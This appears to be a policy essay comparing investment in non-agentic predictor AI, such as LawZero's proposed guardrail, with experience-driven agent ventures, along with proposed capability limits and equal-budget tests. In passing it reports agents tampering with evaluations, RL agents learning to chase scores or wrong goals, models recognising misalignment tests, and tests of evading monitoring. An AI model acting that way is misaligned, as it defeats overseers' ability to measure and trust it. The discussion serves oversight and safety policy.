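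The guardrail would have to be very accurate about rare events. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail blocks any with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. If every action were just below the threshold, about ten a day would still be harmful. A threshold of 0.001% would reduce this to about one every ten days. But checking whether events rated at 0.001% happen once in 100,000 times takes several hundred thousand recorded actions, and such a strict threshold might also block a lot of harmless work.

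LawZero would also have competitors. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks laboratories can catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with evaluations, by making independent monitoring models more capable as their agents improve. A Scientist AI would have to catch more misconduct than those monitors or give buyers better reasons to trust it.

Scientific research is another possible market, and LawZero (2025) mentions drug discovery. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is a network that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs, and doctors then run the trials. Human approval may be a serious handicap in Gwern's trading system, but if human decisions take up 1% of the time needed to develop a drug, removing them makes the process only about 1% faster. A predictor is therefore at little disadvantage to an agent where the physical work is slow and mistakes are expensive.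 Those conditions don't apply to most office software, which is where agents now bring in revenue.

### The opposite bet

The history is equally encouraging to people who want more agency and less human data. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argued in a 2025 essay that AI was entering an "Era of Experience", in which agents would learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. Silver then left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the venture capital firm Sequoia backed the company, and describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining.

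Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, the largest seed round in European history, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Investors included Nvidia and Google (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026). In September, Fortune (2026) described a hiring spree, part of a wave of departures from DeepMind to its rivals. The company had no publicly known technical results by early December.

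John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, is a much smaller bet on learning from experience. Its slides list six researchers, including Carmack and Sutton. According to the slides, the company ruled out language models because they "can know everything without learning anything". The team built a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and moves a real joystick with three motors, while a laptop trains the agent during play. The agent learned to play decently in a few hours, and the team thought human-level play looked feasible. The slides also report that leading agents from simulators did badly once the team added a delay between decision and movement. The work is useful because simulators leave out this problem, but it still concerns Atari games, more than a decade after DQN.

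Ineffable has raised about 31 times as much as LawZero had by August 2025. That may be because investors prefer agents, but it could also be because of Silver's record or because nobody can buy shares in a non-profit. Although Ineffable's method is unfashionable, it is hard to call the company neglected.

LawZero and Ineffable can both cite the events of 2013 to 2020 in support of their bets. LawZero can point out that a method without goals beat the agents. Ineffable can reply that language models now have the lead in investment that agents once had, and that AlphaGo Zero surpassed programs that had learned from people. If the episode supports both underdogs equally, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

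OpenAI's Minecraft agents achieved almost nothing when trained from random weights, which counts against learning from experience alone wherever rewards are rare. Ineffable's best hope is a world where agents can practice easily and results are clear, as in Go, or a way of learning that depends less on rewards. LawZero relies on prediction from human data, which has worked very well, but nobody has shown that customers will pay for it without agency.

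### What a limit on prediction would do

Governments or agreements between companies could also change which designs receive money. When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki released the company's loss figures in November 2026, he proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone for that progress was a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects the next set of transformative abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's own code falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

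Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their view that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. They regard perplexity as the closest thing OpenAI has to a measure of a model's IQ.

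Kaplan replied four days later that he was eager to work on shared measures, but that prediction loss does not account for RL. If the limit were a loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it, but o3, which is more capable by Anthropic's index, would not have. Developers who could not improve pretraining would have a reason to do more RL, and flawed RL environments can teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's points, that laboratories could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

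Kaplan had some evidence that making progress through pretraining is safer. On Anthropic's automated tests of misalignment, where lower scores are better, its Haiku 5.5 model scored 3.19 and the more capable Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He warned that more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so the real improvement may be smaller. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and depends heavily on agents for its income, so there is reason to examine its objections closely, although Pachocki concedes the main one.

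A limit on prediction alone would be a poor policy for non-agentic AI. It would restrict what the Scientist AI is supposed to do best without restricting the training that produces agents. A goal-free system with excellent predictions could reach the limit before an agent with mediocre pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's alternatives avoid some of this. They include capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a laboratory uses a new model to help build the next one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, instead propose limiting the total computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities. If RL and pretraining both counted toward the same limit, a laboratory would gain nothing by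 relabelling one as the other. Their exemption for some narrow safety work might cover a guardrail, but a powerful general predictor would probably still count toward the limit.

Laboratories can also slow RL itself. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks in 2026 on models it intended to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. That was one company's temporary decision, but it shows that a rule could treat RL separately.

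Public money could support predictors, but at least one government fund has backed agents instead. Britain's Sovereign AI (2026) invested in Ineffable because it wants agents that discover knowledge beyond human data. Requiring an independent system to check an agent's riskiest actions would probably help LawZero more than a small grant would, because it would create paying customers for LawZero's guardrail.

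### Tests with equal budgets

Agents may outperform non-agent systems because agency is useful, because agents have received more money, or for both reasons. Comparing the best existing systems of each kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, as the invented figures below illustrate. The figures give the share of tasks each kind of system completes.

| Budget | Agent trained with RL | Predictor with fixed rules |
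|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 30% | 45% |
| $10 million | 45% | 55% |
| $100 million | 60% | Nobody has built one |

The best agent scores higher than the best predictor, 60% to 55%, but the predictor scores higher at both budgets where the two can be compared. The predictor's lead shrinks from 15 points to 10 as the budget grows, so agents might overtake it at budgets above $1 billion. Testing at several budgets would show this trend, whereas a single test could favour either side.

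The budget has to cover everything, including the pretraining that the Minecraft comparison left out and the self-play missing from some estimates for AlphaGo Zero. Where the systems share a pretrained model, researchers should report results both with and without its training in the budget. A company like Ineffable, which is deciding whether to start without a pretrained model, needs the full total. A laboratory that already owns the model only needs to know what the next step requires.

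Keen's slides propose a benchmark that does part of this. An agent would play perhaps eight Atari games in turn for three rounds, with 400,000 frames per game in each round. That is 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Only scores from the last round would count, so an agent would have to remember earlier games while learning new ones. Every agent would get the same amount of experience, though not necessarily the same computing power.

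For agents and predictors, the choice of tasks could decide the result in advance, so a fair test needs several kinds:

- **Choosing experiments.** Each system gets the same number of laboratory tests to identify an unknown property. This would show whether a learned policy beats a predictor with a simple selection rule, as Gwern's argument implies.
- **Guarding an agent.** Each system reviews the same recorded actions, some of them known to be harmful. The measure is how many harmful actions it catches while blocking an equal share of harmless ones.
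- **Finishing work.** An RL agent repairs software, and so does a program that repeatedly carries out whichever step a predictor rates most likely to succeed. The second system is also an agent, but nobody has trained it with rewards, so the difference measures what RL adds.

Researchers should repeat each training run several times, because RL results can vary widely with the random seed. They should also keep the tasks secret until training ends.

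Even with equal budgets, the first comparison would favour agents if the designs were equally good, because developers have spent years refining algorithms such as PPO, while consequence-invariant training is new. Giving both teams the same money and a year to improve their methods, then testing again, would help correct for this. If the predictors gained much more in that year, past investment would probably explain part of the agents' lead. If the agents stayed ahead at every budget and the gap widened, agency itself would be the better explanation.
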